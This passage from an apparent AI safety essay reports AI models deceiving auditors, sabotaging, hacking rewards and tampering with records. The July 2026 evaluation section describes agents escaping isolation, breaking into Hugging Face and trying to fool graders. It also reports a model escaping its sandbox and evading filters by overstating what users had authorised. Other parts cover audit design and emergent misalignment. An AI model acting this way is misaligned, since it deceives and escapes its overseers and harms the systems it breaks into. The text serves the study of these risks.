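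The company, the colleagues and the files may therefore exist only as text that the auditor has written.

Petri mostly looks for bad conduct. Finding out what objective a model is pursuing is harder. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic devised an "auditing game" to measure how well people could do it. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the systems that rate models during training, and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. An AI investigator that later played the same game under realistic conditions won 13 per cent of the time, partly because it stuck with its first ideas. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

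Treutlein and colleagues played a version with five models, three of which were saboteurs. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit at its normal production settings, and a researcher had two hours to reach a verdict on all five models. He classified all five correctly, and was more than 97 per cent confident about each saboteur. Without him, the automated audit would have caught only one saboteur. Its summaries of single transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but for the other two saboteurs the system lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries into one report.

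On the AuditBench models, the AI investigator found the hidden behaviour about 37 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation and a little over half the time with the best tools. It was allowed up to ten guesses per model, so these figures are generous. One model gave glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. The investigator found the trigger without misleading the model about anything, by having it write some user messages, several of which began by mentioning a job at Anthropic.

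A model that suspects a test may behave well to hide its aims. One of Treutlein's saboteurs received an unauthorised order to release another AI system. It reasoned that the order might be a trap, and that refusing would build trust and win it more freedom for real sabotage later. It then refused, as a well-behaved model would have done, and the auditor could tell the difference only because the saboteur had written down its reasoning.

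### Making a false situation believable

An auditor can learn from how such a model behaves only if the model doesn't recognise the test. The auditor therefore has to make it believe, falsely, that the people are real and that its actions have consequences. An AI that does this auditing gets more direct practice in creating false beliefs than it would from any other safety work.

*Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two kinds of clue that can reveal to a model that it is being audited. Some come from a badly made environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or tools whose results contradict one another. Others come from the task, because few real users give an assistant unusual powers, secret information and a reason to misuse both. Anthropic added a classifier that sends implausible steps back to the auditor for rewriting, and rewrote many of the seed instructions. Together, the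 changes produced a median drop of 47.3 per cent in the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test. They also surrounded the bait with so much ordinary detail that some models missed it, so the audit no longer tested how those models would respond to it.

A model can notice that it is being tested without saying so, so counting how often it mentions a test misses some cases. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore measured how often a judge model failed to identify the test when shown one transcript from an audit and one from real use. This "realism win rate" would be 50 per cent if the judge could not tell them apart. In audits that tempted a coding agent to cheat, the average rate rose from 4.6 per cent to 32.8 per cent when the auditor could use real system prompts, tool descriptions and code.

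Real materials did little to make an implausible scenario convincing. In a scenario where the model learns it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it, the win rate stayed near zero with real materials alone, rose to 15 per cent when the scenario was rewritten, and reached 19.3 per cent with both changes. Kissane and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real but harmful conversations for tests. There may be a limit to how convincing an audit of extreme situations can be, since a model may doubt such a situation even when it is real.

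In September, Ahlqvist and colleagues got the tested model to help. The auditor drafts its next move, a copy of the tested model criticises whatever looks staged, and the auditor revises. The copy then compares the versions and picks the one that looks most like real use. With four drafts per move and two rounds of revision for each, the win rates changed as follows:

| Tested model | Ordinary Petri audit | With criticism and revision |
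|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

More capable models are generally harder to fool. In a related experiment, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 mistook ordinary audits for real use 66 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.7. Running the tested model inside software that real users work with, such as Claude Code, also made coding audits more convincing, though the improvement was statistically significant for only two of the five models.

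The auditor in this method uses a copy of the tested model to identify what that model would find suspicious, instead of having to predict it. OpenAI's prompt-injection attacker gets similar help from its simulator. The arrangement gives a model some influence over its own examination, and Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that this could allow collusion, although they saw no sign of any.

More realistic audits also changed the findings. GPT-5.5 looked better because much of its bad conduct had been drastic reactions to blunt provocations, which the realistic audits left out. Sonnet 4.6 looked worse because it went along with harmful steps buried in routine work, often after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Some of the change may be due to differences in what was tested, not only to greater realism, because the revised audits tended to drift from their seed instructions, most of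 all with GPT-5.5.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

Models are recognising tests more often. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (South China Morning Post, June 2026), Chow reported that Chinese models had gone within months from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always voice it.

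An investigator that examines the internals of its successor, Mythos 5.2, found that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 per cent for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how the choices changed. The percentages would be the same whether awareness made a model more careful or less careful.

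Two studies from November tried to measure the effect, and they seem at first to disagree. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found that telling agents they were in a test made no significant difference. However, telling them what the test measured changed their results substantially, and a correct description moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

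The two results may be compatible. The line in the first experiment revealed both that there was a test and that it concerned the agent's behaviour, which comes close to revealing the test's purpose. If so, the danger comes more from a model knowing what the examiner wants to see than from it knowing that it is being examined. Knowing what the examiner wants is a form of opponent modelling, directed at the model's overseers.

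Surprisingly, Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, and that the gap was largest for models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. An unrealistic test can therefore make a model look worse than it is. A scheming model would instead look better than it is, and average results from models that are not scheming can't show how large that error would be.

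### Judging the total evidence

After the tests are done, someone has to draw an overall conclusion from the results, and AI has begun to take part in this too. One of the system cards Anthropic publishes with its models has a section in which Claude reviews the company's alignment assessment.

Bowkis and colleagues think this is where automation could go most badly wrong, even if no agent is scheming. They argue that an automated research programme has to end in an estimate of how likely the next model is to be safe. Researchers can't test this directly by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they rely on stand-ins, such as honesty tests and models with known faults, and must judge how much these reveal about the next model. They must then combine many results that may share the same weaknesses. In their view, human judgement on both tasks is systematically flawed, so agents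 that learn from it will make errors that human reviewers miss. Most sciences correct such errors through later experiments, but here the correction might come after a dangerous model is in use.

Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to catch, mainly because training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Agents can also err in ways that people would not think to check. In one of the paper's examples, an agent saves its test in a file named "scheming_test.py", which the tested model can read. Since copies of one model share their blind spots, agreement among a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than the judgment of one.

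A small calculation shows how much shared weaknesses matter. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is a schemer. A safe model passes every test, and a schemer passes each one with probability one half. If the tests are independent, a model that passes ten of them has a probability of scheming of

1 / (1 + 2^10), or about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten tests have the same flaw, so that a schemer always recognises and passes them. A schemer's chance of passing all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9/2^10, or about 0.101, and the probability that a model with a perfect record is a schemer becomes

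0.101 / (1 + 0.101), or about 9 per cent.

That is roughly ninety times as high, although every test result is accurate. More tests of the same kind would hardly lower it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue their point but do not measure it, and nobody yet knows whether reviewed AI research contains more hidden errors than reviewed human research. Their evidence from current models concerns cruder faults, most of which people can catch. Given impossible coding tasks, Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said in 29 per cent of samples that it had finished. The closest real case is the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, in which an honest system recorded clear signs of sabotage and then left them out of its overall report.

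Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to determine which methods won in their experiment, but people still had to choose those benchmarks and judge how far the results apply to deception in general. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of judgement.

Mistakes are especially hard to detect in research that anticipates a scheming model. A safe model and a skilled schemer would both pass a test that looks sound, so the designer can't tell from the result whether the test works. Auditing games give some feedback because the builders know what fault they put in the model, but they only cover faults that somebody already knew how to build. An agent could study schemers honestly, learn nothing it would misuse, and still convince its overseers that a dangerous model is safe.

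Some safety arguments require less guesswork about a model's aims. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model can work out its own circumstances and get around oversight. A model that fails these tests very likely could not scheme successfully, whatever its aims. Cryptographers use the same kind of worst-case reasoning. The argument no longer holds once a model passes the tests, and it assumes that models don't fail them deliberately.

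### Scoring the parts

| Part of the research | Fixed or responsive target? | Must predict a particular mind? | Needs a false belief? | Resembles overseers or graders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing training methods | fixed | no | no | no |
| Interpreting a model's internals | fixed | helps | no | no |
| Building models with known faults | responsive | helps | helps | closely |
| **Auditing an AI model for hidden aims** | responsive | yes | yes | closely |
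| **Designing tests for deception** | responsive | helps | yes | partly |
| Judging the total evidence | fixed | helps | no | no |

The row for building faulty models describes hidden sabotage that has to survive a search by auditors. For a simple fault such as flattery, the entries would be the same as those in the row for designing training methods.

Auditing requires predicting a mind because the auditor has to conclude what a particular model wants. A test designer can do less of this, since real system prompts and real code make a scenario convincing without any theory of the model being tested. If the model might behave better when it knows it is being observed, both auditing and testing still require it to believe falsely that it isn't.

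"Closely" in the auditing row is open to dispute, because judging whether an agent's work is honest, as an overseer does, differs from judging whether one's surroundings are real, as a tested model does. But both tasks involve searching messages, code and command results for signs that another AI made something up, and the same model may do both. In the main experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the auditor was Sonnet 4.6, and one of the models it learned to convince was another copy of Sonnet 4.6. What the auditor learned was stored in the transcript, not in its weights.

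The last row covers the work that Bowkis and colleagues consider most dangerous to delegate, though it looks harmless by these four questions. Doing that work would also show an AI how its overseers weigh evidence, which is what a schemer would most need to know.

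## How the work becomes training, and what the training rewards

Using a finished model does not change its weights, so premise 2, that doing the work builds the skill, holds in a lasting way only if the work is used in training. This can happen through reinforcement learning, transcripts of past work, or published research.

### Routes into the weights

Reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves is the most direct route. The model attempts the same task several times, and the grader gives attempt i a score r(i). In a common version of the method, training then adjusts the weights in proportion to

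r(i) − the average score of all attempts at that task.

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above average and less likely if it scored below. If all the attempts score the same, the weights don't change. The formula doesn't take into account how the model earned its score.

A developer can also train a model on transcripts of past work by that model or another one. This raises the probability that the model gives to each successive word of the transcript, so the model learns to imitate everything in it, including any tricks. Developers often keep only the transcripts that a grader marked as successful, so transcripts in which a trick fooled the grader stay in the training data.

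This route can connect models that seem separate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training material, so a model that is never released may still influence a released one. OpenAI now plans to filter out synthetic data that could teach misaligned behaviour, and to test unreleased models for misalignment if other models will learn from their output.

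Published research is the slowest route. A paper about auditing can end up in the pretraining text of every later model, including those of rival companies. Reading a paper gives a model knowledge but no scored practice. Knowledge of cryptanalysis adds little to the worry that a model will deceive its overseers. Knowledge of alignment research adds more, because papers on auditing and monitoring describe what overseers look for. Keeping such papers out of the pretraining text would only partly help, since a finished model with internet access can look them up during a job.

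Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning.

### The grader as a second opponent

Cryptanalysis itself doesn't involve reasoning against another mind. But when a model is trained on it with reinforcement learning, a grader has to decide whether the model broke the cipher. If the model can dishonestly influence that decision, the grader becomes a second target.

How much this matters depends on the grader. If the task is to recover a secret key, a program can compare the model's answer with the real key, so a persuasive wrong answer still fails. The model might cheat by finding where the key is stored, but that wouldn't require convincing anyone of something false. At the other extreme, a judge model may grade an audit by reading the auditor's report, in which case a convincing but incorrect report can score as well as a correct one.

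Exploit writing falls in between. The simplest grader checks only whether the attacker captured a secret string. But an attacker may capture it through a different flaw from the intended one, as Mythos Preview sometimes did on ExploitGym. To count only exploits of the intended flaw, the grader must also work out how the attacker got in. Anthropic used a judge model for this when it tested Opus 5 on ExploitGym, and the judge was always the same model as the attacker.

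Anthropic used the judge only for measurement. In training, a judge that reads the agent's record would close some of the shortcuts left open by a grader that checks only the string. It would reward an attacker for using the right flaw, but also for misleading the judge into accepting that it had. Because an overseer would also look at an agent's record and decide whether to accept its work, this way of scoring can turn a task with a fixed target into practice against something very like an overseer.

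### What leaving the work out achieves

If practicing attacks builds the skill, a developer could try leaving attacks out of training. Anthropic has done this with several models, though not as a controlled experiment.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's security skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

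Direct training may still have played a part. Attack tasks suit reinforcement learning unusually well, because free software offers a vast supply of practice targets and checking a break-in is much easier than carrying one out. Mythos Preview also improved more at cyberattacks than at most other things, a pattern that targeted training tends to produce. But this is guesswork by people outside Anthropic, which knows what it trained the model on.

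While training its next model, Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce cyber skill without reducing other skills. The announcement doesn't describe the methods or separate their effect from that of the model's generally lower ability. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks, and that Opus 5 still improved substantially at them because it had become more capable in general. Anthropic gave the same explanation for Sonnet 5's more modest cyber skill.

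The Opus 5 system card compares the two models with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: attempts with a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
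| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets a starting point in an open-source program but no hint about where a flaw might be. The Firefox test starts from known crashes and leaves out some of the browser's defences. The ExploitBench figures cover 410 attempts per model.

Opus 5 came very close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but stayed well behind at exploiting them, as Anthropic emphasises. The comparison with Opus 4.8 is less reassuring, because complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 with Opus 5, even though Anthropic says it left cyber tasks out of both models' training. Public write-ups of some of these flaws may have helped, since Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, but they are unlikely to explain all of the increase.

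The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as close to Fable 5, the general-release model in the same class as Mythos 5, and ahead of Fable 5 on some coding tests. If exploit skill came only from general ability, the gap on Firefox should be smaller than 52 per cent against 88 per cent. Mythos 5 may have had relevant training that Opus 5 lacked, but differences in size or other training could produce the same result. To settle this, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with the cyber tasks and once without, and publish both results.

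Some other results do not fit the simple account of a model that finds flaws but can't use them. Anthropic reports that AISI found Opus 5 about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking its simulated networks, which lack active defenders, and that Opus 5 captured "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts. CyScenarioBench, which the company Irregular built from real incidents, includes simulated employees of varying alertness and monitoring that responds to the attacker. Opus 5 improved much less there than on the tests with fixed targets. General improvement may raise skill against responsive targets more slowly, but Anthropic ran only nine of the benchmark's challenges, and they are also longer and more complicated than the fixed-target tests.

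The next model in the Mythos line, Mythos 5.1, moved further ahead. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber test in the document.

A model may gain security skills without cyber training because coding tasks already teach some of them, as the commentary *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter* suggests of Mythos Preview. Large-scale reinforcement learning on code uses imperfect tasks, so a model can earn reward by exploiting flaws in the tests or graders. That would give it practice at violating a system's assumptions, which is also the core of vulnerability research.

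The commentary offers this as a hypothesis about Anthropic's training, but the behaviour it describes is well known. Researchers call it reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. If the hypothesis is right, a model trained without attack tasks still gets some of the same practice from faulty coding tasks.

### A toy example of the reward for fooling a grader

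A toy calculation shows how training can reward such practice even when most tasks are sound. The numbers are invented, except for the 22 per cent, which comes from the incident described below.

Suppose 22 per cent of the tasks in a training set are impossible, and honest work solves half of the rest. Honest work then scores

0.78 × 0.5 = 0.39

on average and fails on the other 0.61. Now suppose that after every failure the model tries to fool the grader, and that this works one time in ten. It adds

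0.1 × 0.61 = 0.061,

which raises the average score to 0.451. That is a gain of about 16 per cent over honest work, and training will favour it.

An obvious remedy is to remove the impossible tasks. Honest work then scores 0.5 and fails on 0.5, so fooling the grader adds 0.05. The gain has fallen by less than a fifth, because most of the failures were on tasks that the model could have solved but didn't. In general, if honest work solves a share h of the tasks and fooling the grader works with probability f after a failure, the gain is

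f × (1 − h).

A developer can reduce it by making the grader harder to fool, which lowers f, or by giving the model tasks within its ability, which raises h. The second option can limit learning, because a model learns most from tasks it often fails.

Impossible tasks matter more as the model improves. Once honest work solves 90 per cent of the solvable tasks, removing the impossible ones cuts the gain from fooling the grader by two thirds, from about 0.03 to 0.01.

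An impossible task can only teach a model to do more of what fools the grader. If the model makes eight honest attempts, all eight score 0 and the weights stay the same. If one attempt fools the grader instead and scores 1, it is 7/8 above the average and the others are 1/8 below it, so training reinforces whatever that attempt did.

Training on transcripts would spread the same error. If a developer trained another model on every successful transcript from the original task set, about 14 per cent of those transcripts (0.061 / 0.451) would have succeeded by fooling the grader.

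Penalties can change the calculation. Suppose a second check notices an attempt to fool the grader with probability d and gives it a score of −1. The average result of trying, after an honest failure, becomes

0.1 × (1 − d) − d,

which is negative once d is greater than 1/11. Noticing one attempt in ten would be enough to make fooling the grader unprofitable on average. But different methods of fooling it are not equally easy to notice. A method that the second check never catches still earns 0.1, so training may discourage the clumsy methods and leave the subtle ones.

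The example assumes that a model is as likely to fool the grader on a hard task as on an impossible one. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI concentrated heavily on the tasks that seemed impossible.

### The July 2026 evaluation

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could write exploits, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Some left each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages, and some used weaknesses in the same server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This was an evaluation, so nothing that happened in it changed the agents' weights.

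Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

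Failure on difficult tasks drove much of this. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22 per cent), yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents also became more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason.

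This suggests that removing impossible tasks would achieve more than it does in the toy example, but identifying them would be hard. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible with the intended flaw, which is more than the share that nobody has solved. Part of the difference may arise because OpenAI's grader did not check which flaw an agent had used, so an agent could pass an "impossible" task through a different flaw. The never-solved group may also include tasks that are only very hard. A developer who deletes every task that current models fail would also delete the ones they could learn most from.

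The agents were wrong about how they were graded. Within hours, they had worked out how the benchmark generated its secret strings and could have produced the right one for any task. METR points out that submitting it would have earned full marks. But the agents' instructions said that only exploiting the intended flaw counted, and they concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that a model would read their transcripts to check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such reader. Agents that had seen the string in an unapproved way called themselves "poisoned" and thought the imagined reader would fail them for it.

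The agents set out to fool a grader that did not exist. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones. Others looked for ways to change the record of what they had done or to interfere with the grading. One agent coordinated much of this work and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

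The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents hoped that material stored there, including records of other attempts at the benchmark, would reveal how the grader worked. METR thinks they cared more about this than about finding legitimate solutions, since many were already sure their tasks had none. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took shape joined in.

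In terms of the four questions, this began as work on fixed targets. It became opponent modelling when the agents thought about the grader and asked what it would look for, which evidence it would see first and what would make it suspicious. An overseer of AI agents reads much the same evidence.

In the transcripts METR studied, whenever an agent explained why it tampered with its record, the aim was to fool the automated grader. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that agents tried to get past human reviewers. The agents described their deceptions openly in their private reasoning, although anyone with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why, but one possibility it raises is that OpenAI tries not to train on private reasoning, so the models may never have learned to hide things there.

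That is some comfort, because an agent that hides its actions but writes down its intentions is fairly easy to catch. But it doesn't mean the agents would spare human reviewers in other circumstances. They were trying to pass a test that they thought a model would grade.

OpenAI reports that no tampering attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found false tool results in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined, all apparently small trials. Both may be right, because a log can accurately record a result that an agent has faked, though anyone reading the transcript would still see a false result.

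The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, so METR suspects that its overall picture may be too charitable. The investigators also had only a few days, and their assignment did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

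### What earlier training had rewarded

The evaluation can't show how the models came to behave as they did, so OpenAI reviewed records of the reinforcement learning that had produced them, using AI to help examine the models' reasoning and actions. The findings support premise 2 more directly than the attack does.

The message boards began in training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a way out and tried to break into the server that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a missing file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the server, partly by using information they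 had exchanged.

OpenAI says the research model was being trained while the message board and this route to the internet were available. In July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server and erased the old messages, agents running on that model found a new way to leave notes. They could not read the old ones, so whatever remained of the habit was probably in the model's weights. OpenAI thinks that deliberately rewarding collaboration through an official tool during training probably encouraged the habit too.

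Other cases show the reward more clearly. One agent had to recreate a software library that it was allowed to test but not to read. It found a weakness in the set-up, got access to the original and copied it. The grader gave the copy a positive score, which made this behavior more likely in future. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but users of the site could not set one. The agent explored its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time from there, which also earned a positive score.

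One agent was reproducing software and the other was filling in a web page. Neither was doing security research, yet both earned their reward by breaking out of the limits of the task. So at least some documented examples at another company fit the hypothesis about Mythos Preview, that ordinary training on faulty tasks also trains a model to attack systems.

OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident, though most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in a project's past versions. In one run, the model also increasingly probed systems outside the task. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply.

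These trends are what you would expect if the reward was strengthening the behaviour, but they don't prove it. The model was becoming more capable at the same time and might have discovered more shortcuts for that reason alone. The individual cases are stronger evidence because in them the reward directly followed the misconduct. OpenAI hasn't published enough to calculate how much of the skill seen in July came from those rewards rather than the rest of the model's training.

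Having the skill is also different from tending to use it. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it provides for customers' coding agents. This could cut the rate at which agents compromised systems outside their task to less than 1 per cent of the earlier figure. Changing an agent's instructions doesn't remove anything it has learned, so the same weights can apparently behave very differently depending on how people deploy them. Researchers who use a bare set-up, as OpenAI did, can't count on that protection.

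OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but some still get through as tasks become more complex. It now intends to use additional models to grade alignment during training, and to set thresholds at which staff must step in. In the toy example, those graders would be the second check. They would lower the reward for crude misconduct, and their value would depend on how well they detected subtler misconduct.

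### Similar conduct at Anthropic

Anthropic's models have also gone outside their limits, both in cyber tests and in ordinary work. During testing by an outside partner, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox and read files outside its permitted environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

The company found related behaviour when it monitored internal use. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Opus 5 also occasionally tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions. When an early version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service, it tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

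For both models, Anthropic found such conduct in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored. It concluded that the models were trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing an aim of their own. Similarly, the July agents broke into another company's systems to try to pass their tests.

The frequencies aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is a share of single responses, mostly in everyday work where honest effort can succeed. At OpenAI, 1,200 agents out of at least tens of thousands joined the message board, each working for a long time on a benchmark in which many tasks had no honest solution. We can't tell from the 0.01 per cent figure whether an Anthropic model would do better or worse in the same position. METR also notes reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so at least that behaviour isn't unique to OpenAI's training.

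Opus 5's behavior makes it harder to blame cyber training for this conduct. Anthropic deliberately kept cyber tasks out of the model's training, but it still treated barriers as problems to solve and tried to get past restrictions about as often as Mythos 5 did.

By 1 September, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through misaligned actions as "low", up from "very low". It cited greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It also found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what its reasoning reveals. Later agents may therefore not reveal their reasoning as openly as the July agents did.

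## Whether attack training carries over to other settings

Yudkowsky's premise 3 is that practice against other opponents makes an AI more skilled at deceiving its own overseers. Training on attacks might also make a model deceive people more often when nobody has asked it to. A model could gain the skill without using it more often unprompted, so the two changes need separate tests.

Training a model to exploit some flaws can make it better at exploiting others without making it significantly more likely to do so unprompted. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the programs that check the answers. The researchers trained models to exploit some of the flaws and tested them on others. Models from the Qwen family exploited the new flaws significantly more often only when explicitly asked to. Models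 from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family did so whether or not anyone asked.

Most published experiments study behavior, and most use training examples much worse than anything a security team would produce.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant answers ordinary coding requests with insecure code. The users had not asked for flaws, and the assistant didn't mention them. The trained models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad conduct that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example.

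Betley and colleagues' most useful control kept the assistant's answers the same but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Both sets of models learned to write the flawed code, so the code can't have caused the effect by itself. The researchers suggested that the difference lies in what the answer implies about the assistant, since slipping a flaw into a stranger's program suggests malice and supplying one to a teacher does not.

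That is good news for legitimate security work, where the owner of a system wants to know how it fails. But a year later, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested the "teaching" models used as a control and found, in *Conditional misalignment*, that they could still give misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 gave almost none when asked the usual test questions plainly. When the researchers wrapped each question in a request for class materials, with a note that it was for legitimate purposes only, the average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1 per cent. Copies trained on secure code stayed near zero with both versions of the questions. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent.

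Authorised security tasks would naturally contain the kind of wording that brought out the misconduct in GPT-4.1. A developer who trains a model on such tasks and then checks its character with general questions might therefore see nothing wrong, even if the model behaves worse on the security tasks people use it for.

Mixing in good data hides the effect in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of one fifth unrequested insecure code and four fifths ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the plain questions. The rate rose to 22.3 per cent when it was told to format its answers as Python text, which resembles its insecure training code. Companies always mix their training data, so this result is more informative about real models than the original experiment.

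None of these are tests of scheming. A typical question is how to make a quick buck. The model has no overseer to deceive and no plan to conceal, and a vile answer is very easy to detect.

### How often the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, asked how general the result is. They note that the original headline figure of about 20 per cent came from eight questions picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the figure was 6 per cent. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence, had each model complete them, and had a judge model rate the completions. For each model, they compared a copy trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code:

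effect = misalignment after insecure training − misalignment after secure training.

The subtraction matters because almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training a little.

The effect also appeared in GPT-4o, where the largest increase, 23 percentage points, was on a test of deception. Of twelve open models, only two showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Those two were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, from the only families tested above 200 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with size. The low count is therefore less reassuring for anyone who plans to hand research to the largest models available.

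More encouragingly, the models could learn most of the task without becoming significantly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that led to misalignment, that copy had already learned at least 90 per cent of the task. In the other two it had learned 75 and 87 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the task by step 8 of about 40, and its behaviour worsened only after that.

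Stopping early may be harder in research training than in this experiment. It is obvious when a model has learned a few thousand similar coding examples, but reinforcement learning on hard security problems continues for as long as the model keeps improving. The finding of "no significant misalignment" also applies only to one set of prompts. Under adversarial prompts, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

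### When training rewards cheating

Supervised training on bad examples does not closely resemble how a model would learn to do research. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran a more realistic experiment, using reinforcement learning to train a model on the company's own coding tasks. They first told the model about some ways to cheat on the tasks, either in its instructions or through invented documents added to its earlier training. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved badly in unrelated tests, including tests of sabotage and of cooperation with malicious people.

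Outsiders could not check this, because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore rebuilt the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four open models and three working cheats, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the instructions described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to use them anyway, but broader misconduct followed only some of the time.

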